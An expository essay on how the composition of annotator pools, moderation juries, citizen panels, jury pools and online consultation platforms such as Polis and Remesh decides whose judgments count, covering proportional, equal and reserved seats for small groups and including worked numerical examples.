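The 2026 studies of HateXplain and of safety ratings both found that majority labels hid disagreement. *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers from seven conferences, adds that some disagreement never appears even in the individual labels. Annotators in insecure work may give the answer they think the client wants, because an honest but unusual answer could cost them money. Many projects also show annotators a label from an AI model and ask them to check it, and people tend to confirm a plausible suggestion.

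If so, the labels from even a perfectly balanced pool could include few minority opinions. The review cannot show how common this is, because it selected papers in which annotation was a substantial topic, and such papers are more likely than most to discuss its problems. A developer can easily reduce both pressures by paying people whether or not they agree with others and by hiding the model's label until they have answered.

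Majority vote can also hide a large minority view that is not concentrated in any one group. In DICES-350, about a third of all individual ratings were "unsafe", but a conversation needed more than half of its ratings to be "unsafe" to get that label. The majority label differed from an expert's on 34 per cent of conversations, and in most of these the expert had chosen "unsafe" and the majority "safe". A lower threshold would have flagged more conversations regardless of how the groups were weighted.

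In DIVE, the diverse pool was stricter than trained reviewers, at least on images that raised concerns about bias, many of which the reviewers had passed as safe. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that a diverse pool is better at catching problems that reviewers tend to miss. That is plausible, but they used the higher of each annotator's two harm scores, which made the pool's verdicts stricter. They also had no demographic information on the reviewers, so they could not separate the effects of training from those of background.

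### Whose labels count as correct

The researchers often use terms that favour one set of labels. Aroyo and colleagues call the experts' labels "gold" and the diverse pool's labels "platinum". Rastogi and colleagues call it a "false negative" when reviewers or software pass an image that the equal pool considers harmful, which treats the equal pool's judgement as correct. Suvarna and colleagues recommend members' labels as the gold standard.

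Studying annotator pools can show whose judgments a developer counted, and sometimes how often another rule would have changed the label, but not whose judgments the developer should have counted. A developer could use the same 104 ratings of the conversation about the lynching tree to label either how Americans in general would react to it or harm that most of them overlook.

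## What the public accepts as a legitimate panel

A developer choosing between panels could ask the public which one it would accept. Researchers call such acceptance perceived legitimacy. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, distinguish it from normative legitimacy, which concerns whether an authority's power is justified. A survey can measure perceived legitimacy because it is a fact about what people think.

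The usual measure of legitimacy comes from research on courts. The political scientist James Gibson defines legitimate institutions as those that people recognise as appropriate decision-makers even when they disagree with the decisions. Researchers therefore ask survey respondents whether they trust a panel, consider it impartial and think it should have the authority to decide. The answers are most informative when respondents dislike the outcome, because people who get their way seldom object to the process.

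### Expert panels and user juries

Pan and colleagues surveyed 93 American Facebook users. They selected nine real posts that might count as hate speech, misinformation or incitement to violence, and chose nearly all of them because an earlier group had disagreed strongly about removing them. Each respondent saw four decisions, supposedly made by a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel and a jury of Facebook users, but the researchers had chosen at random whether each post stayed up. Respondents rated the process on a scale from 5 to 25.

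Expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 points higher than algorithms, although the researchers had predicted that juries would score highest because they are democratic. The other differences were small enough to be chance. Whether people agreed with the decision mattered much more. Someone who fully agreed rated the process about 7.4 points higher than someone who fully disagreed, over four times the gap between experts and juries. The effect may be smaller for ordinary posts, which divide people less.

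In their comments, 30 per cent of respondents worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26 per cent thought the vetting would be too lax. One objected to the reference population, complaining that Facebook users tend to be middle-aged. The survey can't show whether minorities judge juries differently, because only about three of the 93 respondents were Black.

If outcomes matter this much, allocating seats fairly may do little to win over a group that keeps losing. People may also support extra seats partly because of the decisions they expect to result.

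### Nine kinds of moderator

In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,000 Americans in July and August 2023 about who should decide whether content on a platform such as Facebook is "harmfully misleading". The nine possible moderators were three kinds of expert panel, three kinds of lay jury, an algorithm, the head of the company and a coin flip.

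Lay juries had 3, 30 or 3,000 members, who either had or had not passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning. The members of lay juries and expert panels either discussed the content or judged it separately. Each respondent rated their agreement with five statements about each of 20 moderators, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and chose the better moderator in each of ten pairs. When giving the ratings, respondents had to imagine that they disagreed with the moderator's decision, so even a neutral score of 4 shows some willingness to accept an unwelcome result.

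The table gives the scores for the simplest version of each moderator. The juries and expert panels have three members who do not discuss the content, and the lay jurors have not taken a test.

| Moderator | Legitimacy score |
|---|---|
| Experts in the subject | 4.17 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Professional journalists | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced jury | 3.61 |
| Nationally representative jury | 3.45 |
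| Jury of the platform's users | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

A random jury of users is also representative, but of the platform rather than the country. The nationally representative jury scored 0.29 points higher than the random jury of users, and the balanced jury scored another 0.17 points higher. The reference population may therefore have mattered more to respondents than the choice between representation and balance. Wording could also explain some of the 0.29-point difference, since only the description of the national jury included the word "representative".

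Respondents saw lay juries of 30 as more legitimate than juries of three, but juries of 3,000 as no more legitimate than juries of 30. The knowledge test also increased perceived legitimacy. Discussion did the same for most panels, but it added almost nothing for a balanced jury of three, perhaps because respondents imagined partisans arguing. Discussion roughly eliminated the balanced jury's small lead over the representative one.

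With 30 members, a test and discussion, the representative jury scored 4.21 and the balanced jury 4.15. Both scored about the same as subject experts working separately, although experts who could talk to one another scored about 4.33. When respondents chose between pairs of panels, they picked these two juries 68 and 67 per cent of the time, and experts with discussion 66 per cent of the time. A lay panel with these features can apparently be about as acceptable as an expert one, whether it is described as representative or balanced.

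#### Republicans and Democrats

Republicans and Democrats gave similar scores to lay juries, but Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did. Republicans still rated experts above the simplest lay juries, but they rated the best lay juries above experts who could discuss the content. Democrats preferred those experts to the best lay juries, and independents rated the two about equally, at 4.01 for the juries and 3.98 for the experts.

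Republicans also rated lay juries higher when members had passed a knowledge test, though the test made no clear difference for balanced juries. Martel and colleagues infer that Republicans' doubts about experts have more to do with who the experts are than with expertise itself.

### How close this comes to a test of the two notions

Martel and colleagues' comparison of juries comes closest to directly testing how the public views representative and egalitarian diversity in content moderation. The nationally representative jury follows population shares, and a politically balanced jury presumably gives the main parties equal numbers. But the two large American parties are similar in size, so both methods would produce a similar partisan balance. If the parties had 52 and 48 per cent of partisans, a proportional jury of 30 partisans would split 16 to 14, while an equal jury would have 15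 from each party.

That one-seat difference is smaller than the usual variation in a random draw. If the parties were equal in size, a random jury of 30 partisans would give one of them at least 20 seats about one time in ten, and a random jury of three would come entirely from one party a quarter of the time. Respondents may have liked balance because it protects against a lopsided draw, and someone who believes in proportional seats could want the same protection.

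The two descriptions also use different traits. The representative jury matched the country by "age, race, gender, etc.", while the balanced jury was balanced only by politics. Respondents who preferred one jury may have cared more about the traits than the rule. The balanced jury's description did not define balance, so some respondents may have taken it to mean seats in proportion to each party's support.

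No small minority had anything at stake in the comparison. A religious group making up 2 per cent of the population would supply about 60 of 3,000 respondents, too few to affect the overall scores much.

### Equal seats in Belgium

Belgium provides a more direct comparison because its language groups differ in size. Dutch-speaking Flemings are the majority, and Francophones are roughly two-fifths of the population. In *Mini-Publics in Deeply Divided Societies*, Germann, Mueller and Pow studied what both groups want from mini-publics, which are panels of ordinary citizens, usually chosen by lot, who discuss a policy and make recommendations. Like Martel and colleagues, they used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge invented panels whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate each feature's effect separately.

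The two groups agreed about most of the nine features. But the Flemish majority favoured proportional representation and decisions by simple majority, while the Francophone minority favoured equal representation and decisions by a qualified majority, such as two-thirds of the votes.

In the experiment, each group preferred the rules that give it more power. Self-interest or the ideal of equal participation could explain this. Since the groups disagree, a national average could show a preference for proportional seats simply because there are more Flemings.

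The division of seats and the voting rule can partly substitute for each other. On a proportional panel of 60 Flemings and 40 Francophones, the Flemings could win a simple majority by themselves. If a decision needed two-thirds of the votes, they would have to persuade at least seven Francophones. Germann and colleagues argue that the groups need a compromise on seats and voting rule that both can accept, and proportional seats with a two-thirds rule would be one candidate.

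The same compromise would not protect a group of 2 per cent, because the other 98 per cent of members could reach two-thirds without it. It also suits moderation poorly. When neither side reaches the threshold, the post still has to stay up or come down, so whoever chooses the default decides the hardest cases.

Belgians may also find equal seats more natural than others do, since their constitution already requires equal numbers of French-speaking and Dutch-speaking ministers, with the possible exception of the prime minister. *Designing mini-publics for divided societies*, by Pow, Germann and Mueller, describes conjoint experiments in both Belgium and Northern Ireland. But Northern Ireland's two main communities are now close in size, so proportional and equal seats would differ little there, much as for the American parties.

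### When people object to extra seats

When groups get equal seats, a small group has more than its population share, and an experiment in Ireland suggests that people may resent this. Germann (2025), in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, asked 1,308 Irish residents to judge an imaginary decision about a universal basic income that always went against their own preference. They saw the process as fairer, by about 60 per cent of a standard deviation, when it involved a mini-public that closely matched the population.

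This gain fell by roughly half when university graduates exceeded their population share by five percentage points. It fell by about the same amount when people on the other side of the debate were overrepresented by five points, and it vanished when they were overrepresented by 20. Graduates reacted to extra graduates much as everyone else did, so people do not always favour a rule that gives their own group more seats.

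If a panel divided its seats equally between a group making up 2 per cent of the population and everyone else, the small group would exceed its population share by 48 percentage points. Germann's results do not test such a panel, though they look discouraging for it. Graduates are a relatively advantaged group, and nobody gave respondents a reason why graduates or political opponents should have extra seats.

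People may be more willing to accept a departure from random selection when there is a reason for it. *Is sortition the ideal?* (2026) reports two British experiments on climate assemblies, in which the public was more supportive when organisers deliberately recruited from groups the policy might particularly affect than when they used a purely random sample. This fits a normic argument better than an egalitarian one, because the groups are chosen for their connection to the subject. Targeted recruitment can also stop once a group reaches its share of the population, so support for it does not imply support for equal seats.

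*Balancing Perspectives in Public Participation* (Guilleaume, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Groningen, compared proportional and equal places more directly, but for opinions rather than social groups. The 306 participants, mostly students, read about a fictional Dutch forum on nuclear power. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the acceptability of its recommendations at 0.80 when each opinion's share of places matched its frequency in Dutch society and 0.83 when all opinions had equal places.

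The difference is negligible, but participants may not have fully absorbed the descriptions. Those who read about equal places did not rate the forum's opinions as more diverse, though they did rate it as less representative of opinion in society (4.34 out of 7, compared with 4.81). Some may have noticed that places were not proportional and not minded.

### A survey about a small group

Nobody seems to have asked the public to choose between proportional and equal seats for a very small group. The moderators who picked their own juries in the jury learning experiment did not face that choice either. An experiment on content moderation could fill the gap as follows:

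1. Describe a panel of 100 people and a religious group that makes up 2 per cent of the platform's users, and state that percentage clearly.
2. Give the group 2, 10 or 50 seats at random. The middle option would show whether people would settle for a guaranteed minimum.
3. Vary whether the posts concern the group's religion. If people support extra seats only for those posts, their reason is probably normic.
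4. For some respondents, replace the religious group with an equally small but powerful one, such as the very rich. Someone who wants equal shares for all groups should treat the two alike.
5. Show respondents actual decisions, including some they disagree with, to separate their view of the panel from their view of the result.
6. Recruit about 1,000 members of the religious group and 1,000 other people, and report their answers separately.

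Oversampling matters here for the same reason as in an annotator pool. The margin of error on a yes-or-no question would be about 13 percentage points with 60 members of the group and about three with 1,000.

### Acceptance and fairness

Pan and colleagues cite research showing that people cooperate more with institutions they regard as legitimate and accept more of those institutions' unpopular decisions. Public acceptance may also help justify a panel, if the panel's authority rests partly on the consent of the people it governs. If members of a small group overwhelmingly reject a panel, the organiser has good reason to find out why.

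Researchers cannot use a survey to choose between proportional and equal seats without first deciding how to weight its respondents. The usual average counts every person once, which weights groups by their size. Suppose 98 per cent of users give a panel 5 out of 7 and the remaining 2 per cent, all from one minority, give it 1. The average is 4.92, so the panel looks widely acceptable. Giving the two groups equal weight lowers the average to 3. A researcher who reports only one of these averages has already chosen between proportional and equal weight.

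People can also approve of a panel without knowing how it will treat them. Respondents to the survey by Martel and colleagues judged descriptions of panels without seeing any decisions. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) simulated decisions using toxicity ratings collected by Kumar and colleagues. They repeatedly drew teams of 20 moderators and, for each comment, let one randomly chosen member who had rated it decide whether to remove it. They then calculated how much of the toxicity perceived by each group these decisions removed.

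Teams that matched the US population still protected some groups less than others. Of the four racial groups, Black users had the smallest reduction in perceived toxicity. Across the team compositions that Chen and Lee based on real populations, moderation removed 9 to 11 per cent of the toxicity that lesbian, gay and bisexual users perceived, compared with 14 to 18 per cent for other users.

Equal seats would not reliably have fixed this. When one moderator decided each comment, LGB users were as well protected as others once they made up about 40 per cent of the team, so half the seats would have been more than enough. When a majority of five moderators decided, LGB users needed about 70 per cent. Under the same majority rule, Black users needed about 60 per cent of the seats to be as well protected as White users, but equal places for four racial groups would have given them only a quarter.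 The majority results are less certain because Chen and Lee had to estimate how people would have judged comments they never rated.

Equal protection is also only one standard of fairness. The simulations count the toxicity moderation removes but not the harmless comments it removes by mistake, so a team that deleted every comment would get a perfect score for protecting every group.

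## Courts, citizen panels and online consultations

Organisers of real panels have to allocate seats before anyone knows which rule the public would prefer. In 2007, researchers convened a mini-public to discuss the ethics of the BC BioLibrary, a store of human tissue for health research that the Canadian province of British Columbia was creating. They recruited residents roughly in proportion to the Canadian census, but gave at least two seats each to First Nations people and people with genetic or chronic disabilities. The researchers, quoted by Steel and colleagues, explained that the subject could affect these two groups disproportionately.

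A minimum of two seats can make a large difference to a small group. If a group makes up 4 per cent of the population, a random panel of 25 has a 36 per cent chance of including none of its members and only a 26 per cent chance of including two or more. Two seats are 8 per cent of that panel, twice the group's share of the population. On a panel of 50, two seats would match the group's share, so a fixed minimum favours small groups only when the panel is also small. The minimum might not have favoured people with chronic disabilities, because a broad definition of disability could cover far more than 8 per cent of a province.

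The minimum guaranteed seats for both groups, though seat numbers can't show whether those members changed anyone's mind. But because the members talked before giving their advice, a person with a genetic condition could raise a problem that nobody else had considered, and the others could discuss it.

### Three hybrids and a weaker standard

Steel and colleagues classify the British Columbia panel as a hybrid of representative and normic diversity. They describe three hybrids, all of which take their list of groups from the reference population:

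- Representative and egalitarian: every group in the population gets the same number of seats.
- Representative and normic: seats follow population shares, except that certain marginalised groups get more.
- Representative, egalitarian and normic: seats are equal, except that certain marginalised groups get more than the dominant ones.

Suppose a panel has 24 seats and the population is made up of four groups, with shares of 70, 20, 6 and 4 per cent. Only the smallest group has a history of facing discrimination.

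| Rule | 70% group | 20% group | 6% group | 4% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 17 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Representative and egalitarian | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Representative and normic | 15 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| All three | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

The 3 and the 9 in the last column are arbitrary, because neither normic hybrid specifies how many extra seats a marginalised group should get. British Columbia's organisers also had to pick a number, and they chose two extra seats.

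One problem that can arise with British Columbia's approach is that the group with 6 per cent gets one seat, while the slightly smaller marginalised group gets three. Steel and colleagues warn that the representative and normic hybrid may give too little voice to people who have suffered less discrimination, and suggest the third hybrid as a possible remedy. In the example, the third hybrid gives 70 per cent of the population only 21 per cent of the seats.

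Any of the hybrids can also take account of how similar the groups are. A panel of Christians and Jews would then be less diverse than a panel of Christians and Sikhs, if Judaism is closer to Christianity than Sikhism is. This could weaken the incentive to split a group to gain seats, since two nearly identical halves would add little diversity. However, somebody would have to decide how similar the groups are, which could be as contentious as deciding how many seats they get.

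In a passage that Steel and colleagues quote, the political theorists Robert Goodin and John Dryzek say that a mini-public needs only "some claim to representativeness". The social characteristics and points of view found in the wider society should be substantially present, but not necessarily in the same proportions. An Australian panel, for instance, could have a higher proportion of Aboriginal people than the Australian population.

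All four panels in the table would arguably meet this standard, although one seat may be too few to make a group "substantially" present. The standard requires every group to be on the panel but does not determine how to divide the remaining seats. That is probably enough if the panel only has to raise the relevant considerations. If the panel votes, the division of seats matters again, because the largest group has a majority on two of the four panels and at most a quarter of the seats on the others.

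### Extra places for people who may drop out

An organiser who recruits more members of a small group than its share requires may still be aiming for a proportional panel. Citizens' assemblies usually set proportional quotas, according to *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025), but members often drop out. In 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, members of financially and socially marginalised groups dropped out at substantially higher rates. Some organisers therefore recruit extra people from groups in which they expect more dropouts. If a fifth of a group's members usually drop out, an organiser has to recruit ten to finish with eight.

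*Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026) describes a British citizens' panel that used this method. Its members, in Hampshire and London, considered a technology that uses cables to detect vibrations. The organisers based their quotas on the 2021 census, then raised them for people under 30 and for racially minoritised groups, because both groups are more likely to leave such panels. In Hampshire they filled none of the quotas for ethnic minority groups, so white people were overrepresented. In both places they recruited too few people without qualifications.

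Reweighting can't repair such a shortfall in a discussion, because it can't add the arguments that absent people would have made. A panel's quotas are a poor guide to who took part, so organisers ought to publish attendance as well.

The organisers designed the sample to match Southampton, a city in Hampshire. For the London half of the panel, they looked for Londoners with similar demographics instead of setting separate quotas. This makes the two halves easier to compare. But London is more ethnically mixed than Southampton, so a London panel that met these quotas exactly would still under-represent London's ethnic minorities.

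### The American jury pool

American courts have a proportional rule with legal force. The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to an impartial jury, and the courts interpret this as a jury drawn from a fair cross-section of the community. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Berghuis, Warden v. Smith* (2010) restates what a defendant must prove to make an initial case that a court has broken the rule:

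1. The missing group is a "distinctive" one in the community.
2. Its share of the people called for jury selection is not fair and reasonable in relation to its numbers in the community.
3. The shortfall results from "systematic exclusion" in the selection process.

The Court took this test from *Duren v. Missouri*, a 1979 case about a law that let any woman opt out of jury service. Women were such a large group that simple percentages were enough to show the problem, since they made up 54 per cent of those eligible in the county but only 14.5 per cent of the panels from which courts picked juries.

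The defendant in the 2010 case, Diapolis Smith, was an African American whom an all-white jury in Kent County, Michigan, had convicted of murder in 1993. African Americans made up 7.28 per cent of the county's eligible jurors and 6 per cent of the pool in the six months before the trial. The courts had two main ways to measure the gap:

- Absolute disparity is the group's share of eligible people minus its share of the pool: 7.28 − 6 = 1.28 percentage points.
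- Comparative disparity is the absolute disparity divided by the group's share of eligible people: 1.28 ÷ 7.28 = 18 per cent.

So African Americans were 18 per cent less likely than eligible people in general to be in the pool. The shortfall looks trivial by one measure and fairly serious by the other. The table adds three comparisons. The shares for *United States v. Royal*, an earlier case that the U.S. Supreme Court cites, were calculated from its two published disparities. The last row is invented.

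| Case | Share of eligible people (%) | Share of pool (%) | Absolute disparity (points) | Comparative disparity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Duren* | 54 | 14.5 | 39.5 | 73 |
| *Smith* | 7.28 | 6 | 1.28 | 18 |
| *Royal* | 4.9 | 1.9 | 2.97 | 61 |
| Complete exclusion of a small group | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 |

Absolute disparity understates the exclusion of a small group because it can never exceed the group's share of the population. In the last row, a court that excluded every member of the group would have a smaller absolute disparity than Kent County did. Michigan asked the Supreme Court to require an absolute disparity of more than 10 points. Smith's lawyers replied that a group making up less than 10 per cent of the population would then have no remedy even if officials excluded all of its members. The Court did not decide whether to adopt this threshold.

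Comparative disparity has the opposite fault, because it can make a difference of one or two people look very large. If a group makes up 1 per cent of eligible people, a random pool of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of including none of them. The comparative disparity would then be 100 per cent by chance alone.

A third method, the standard deviation test, estimates whether chance could explain the gap. The result depends on the size of the pool. Kent County's gap of 1.28 points would be about 1.6 standard deviations in a random pool of 1,000 people, which chance could easily produce. In a pool of 10,000, the same gap would be 4.9 standard deviations, and chance almost certainly could not produce it. The test therefore helps to rule out chance but is little help in judging how much a shortfall matters. The Supreme Court called all three methods imperfect and declined to choose among them.

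#### The pool and the jury

The cross-section rule applies to the pool, not to the 12 people who hear the case. Even if the court had drawn Smith's 12 jurors at random from a pool that matched Kent County's eligible population, there would have been a 40 per cent chance that none of them was African American. With the actual pool, which was 6 per cent African American, the chance would have been 48 per cent. Real juries are not random draws from the pool, because lawyers can challenge individual jurors.

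A county seats juries all year, so a proportional pool gives each group roughly its share of jury service over time. British Columbia's organisers had a single panel, so later panels could not make up for an unlucky draw. A defendant is in the same position, with only one jury. A proportional pool gives small groups a fair chance to serve, but it does not guarantee that any particular defendant's jury will include them.

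Smith lost because he could not prove systematic exclusion. The county had assigned jurors to local district courts first and sent the rest to the court that tried serious crimes. Some officials believed that this used up most of the minority jurors, especially in Grand Rapids, where 85 per cent of the county's African Americans lived. The month after jury selection for Smith's trial, the county reversed the order. Over the next 11 months the average comparative disparity fell from 18 to 15.1 per cent. If the eligible population had stayed the same, this would mean that the African American share of the pool rose from 6 to about 6.2 per cent. The Supreme Court found this change too small to show that the old order had caused the shortfall.

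Social and economic pressures may explain more of the underrepresentation. Smith's expert testified that African Americans in the county were less likely to receive or return the jury questionnaire and more likely to ask for a hardship exemption. The Court has never clearly decided whether underrepresentation with such causes can violate the rule. If not, a court with unrepresentative jury pools can still comply, as long as it did not create the obstacles.

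### How Polis scores a comment

Online consultations can include thousands of people, so they have less need to ration seats. They still have to decide which of the participants' ideas count as common ground. On Polis, a platform that informed Taiwan's national policy on ridesharing, people submit short comments on a policy question and vote on one another's comments. Polis then ranks the comments by a score that takes account of groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, part of the platform's own documentation, explains the calculation:

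1. For each group, count the votes on the comment and how many of them are "agree".
2. Add 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of votes, then divide the first figure by the second. This estimates the probability that a random member of the group agrees.
3. Multiply the estimates for all the groups.

The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody in the group has voted and keep it from jumping to 0 or 1 after only a few votes.

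Suppose 1,000 people take part, 900 in one group and 100 in another, and all of them vote on three comments.

| Comment | Agreement in large group (%) | Agreement in small group (%) | Agreement among all participants (%) | Average of the two groups (%) | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 10 | 82 | 50 | 0.10 |
| Q | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0.49 |
| R | 100 | 45 | 94.5 | 72.5 | 0.45 |

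For Q, the calculation is (631 ÷ 902) × (71 ÷ 102) = 0.49. Polis ranks Q first, whereas both proportional and equal weighting would rank R first. Multiplying penalises uneven support, so the Polis score is stricter than an equally weighted average of the groups.

The small group can therefore keep a comment from scoring well, and so can the large one. If all 100 members of the small group disagreed with a comment and all 900 others agreed, the score would be about 0.01. The Computational Democracy Project presents this as a defence against the "tyranny of the majority". The veto applies only to the ranking, so the comment stays in the conversation and the organisers can still act on it.

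A very small group has less power to lower a comment's score, because the adjustment that prevents extreme estimates from a few votes also keeps the group's estimated agreement from falling close to zero. If three people form a group and all vote against a comment, their estimated agreement is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2, and the comment could still score 0.2.

#### Equal numbers or equal rates

*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) compares Polis with Remesh, another consultation platform that the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya. Remesh typically uses groups that the organiser specifies beforehand, such as Israelis and Palestinians, and scores a comment by its approval rate in the group that approves of it least. This is a form of maximin, and like the Polis score it ignores the size of the groups.

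The two formulas nevertheless give their highest scores to different patterns of support. In an example by Blair and colleagues, one group has 70 people, the other has 30, and 60 people in total approve of a comment. Remesh's score is highest if 42 approvers come from the large group and 18 from the small one, so that both groups approve at a rate of 60 per cent. Polis's score is highest if 30 come from each group, because the product of the approval rates is then 30/70 × 30/30 = 0.43, compared with 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for the 42/18 split.

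If we treat a comment's approvers as a focal group, Remesh rewards representative diversity among them and Polis rewards egalitarian diversity. Organisers who choose between the platforms for their features may be choosing between these notions without realising it. Among comments that 60 per cent of people support, Polis would give the best score to one that everyone in the minority and fewer than half of the majority support.

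#### Groups made from votes

Polis groups people who vote similarly, without asking for their religion or ethnicity to do so. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* explains that it uses k-means, a standard clustering method. Polis chooses the number of groups using a statistical measure of how well the clusters separate.

Because the method groups people by how they vote, a religious minority gets a veto only if its members vote alike and differently enough from everybody else to form a cluster. If they make up 2 per cent of participants, the method may well put them in a larger cluster, where they would have almost no influence on the score. Conversely, a small faction with no history of exclusion can get a veto by disagreeing with the rest. Grouping people by votes does avoid the need to collect sensitive information or to presume that people of one religion or ethnicity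 think the same way.

The choice of clusters can also change the ranking, as noted in the documentation. If Polis divided the 900 people in the example into two like-minded groups of 450, Q's score would fall to 0.34 and R's would stay at 0.45, putting R first. As with equal weighting, splitting a like-minded group gives its members more influence, in this case because their opinion enters the product twice.

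Blair and colleagues object to relying on a single division of the participants and propose scores that average over many. Each comment divides participants into those who approve of it and those who don't. For each division, one of the proposed scores takes the share of all participants who are on one side and approve of the comment being evaluated, multiplies it by the corresponding share for the other side, and multiplies the result by four so that the maximum is 1. In tests, the new scores were much more stable than Polis's when many votes were missing.

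This stability has a drawback for small groups. A 50–50 split can contribute up to 1 to the average, but a 99–1 split can contribute at most 0.04. A group of 1 per cent that disagrees with everyone else on one issue could therefore hardly lower a comment's score. Polis protects such a group well if it forms its own cluster and poorly otherwise, while the new score gives it a small but more predictable influence.

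### Asking the world about AI

Companies that build chatbots have begun to consult the public about how the chatbots should behave. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit laboratory, runs one of the largest efforts, Global Dialogues. In 2025 it held six rounds with people in more than 70 countries. About 1,000 participants in each round discussed subjects such as a chatbot's personality and people's intimate relationships with AI. AI laboratories use the data to test whether their models match public values.

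Banks (2025), writing for Prolific, the company that recruited the participants, describes the sampling plan in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*. Prolific grouped countries into regions and allocated places by each region's share of the world's population, so Southeast Asia, with 8.5 per cent of the world's people, would get 8.5 per cent of the places. Where Prolific had plenty of potential participants, it also balanced the sample by sex and country. In regions where people were harder to reach, it accepted participants from any country in the region on a first-come, first-served basis.

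The plan described by Banks allocates places to regions in proportion to population, so it would include a much smaller share of Americans than most annotator pools do. It does little for small groups within a region and sets no minimum for ethnic or religious minorities. A country of ten million people would get about one place in 1,000, and if its region filled places first come, first served, that place could go to someone in a neighbouring country with better internet access.

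The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes the project's methods for combining answers as "bridging-based", meaning they look for statements with support across groups, and says they are meant to capture minority concerns as well as majority opinion. The project's dialogues run on Remesh.

Scoring statements by their lowest approval rate in any group is difficult when samples are small. Suppose an organiser did this across 20 countries with five participants each, and 70 per cent of each country's population approved of a statement. There would be a 97 per cent chance that at least one country's sample showed approval of 40 per cent or less, so the statement would look divisive only because the samples were tiny. As with maximin training, the remedy is to oversample the small groups before scoring, or to define groups large enough to measure.

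#### When the summary loses the minority

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used a looser sample for its own consultation. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible chatbot answers to sensitive questions. The company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave, and changed some of the document's wording as a result. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has roughly 4 per cent of the world's people, and all had to be able to read English. OpenAI describes the pool as a wide spread of perspectives but acknowledges that the language requirement biased it.

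The participants also wrote and rated criteria for a good answer. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published these criteria in two versions in *CoVal*. The full version keeps about 15 criteria per question, including ones that contradict each other. The core version keeps up to four compatible criteria with high average ratings. The researchers say the core version often reflects the biases of the pool's dominant perspectives.

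One question was about the economic advantages of polygyny (marriage to several wives) in rural Senegal. The full list of criteria includes relevant Islamic context explaining why people there practise and accept it. The core list includes a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies, but omits the religious context. There is no evidence that a Muslim participant wrote the omitted criterion, and another participant had asked for no religious commentary. But a member of a small group might contribute a criterion like this, and a short list of popular criteria would omit it.

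The usual test would not detect the loss. Hitzig and colleagues checked how often each version ordered pairs of answers the same way as the crowd's average ranking. The full version matched 75 per cent of the time and the core 76 per cent. A summary can match the average opinion while omitting most of what a minority said. Publishing the full version at least lets other researchers look for the minority's views.

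### What another rule would have produced

These institutions found compromises they could use without agreeing on a theory of diversity. An organiser can reserve two seats, recruit extra people to allow for dropouts, or combine a proportional sample with a score that rewards support across groups. The organiser still can't tell whether a different rule would have led to a different decision. British Columbia ran its panel only with the reserved seats, so nobody knows what the other members would have recommended without the people who filled them.

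Kent County changed its rule, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, and this one covered who entered the jury pool rather than what juries decided. Smith could have strengthened his case by comparing the pool with those of the local district courts or the federal court in the same region. Such a comparison was available in *Duren*, where women were nearly 40 per cent of those who served on juries in the federal court covering the same territory.

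Consultations that keep their votes are easier to study. Anyone with the data from a Polis conversation can rank the comments again under proportional weights, equal weights or Remesh's minimum and count how many of the top ten change. This holds the participants and their comments fixed, but a different mix of people might have written different comments. To compare rules for deliberating panels, an organiser would have to convene several panels under each rule, give them all the same question and compare their recommendations. Each rule needs several panels because one persuasive member could sway the result of a single panel.
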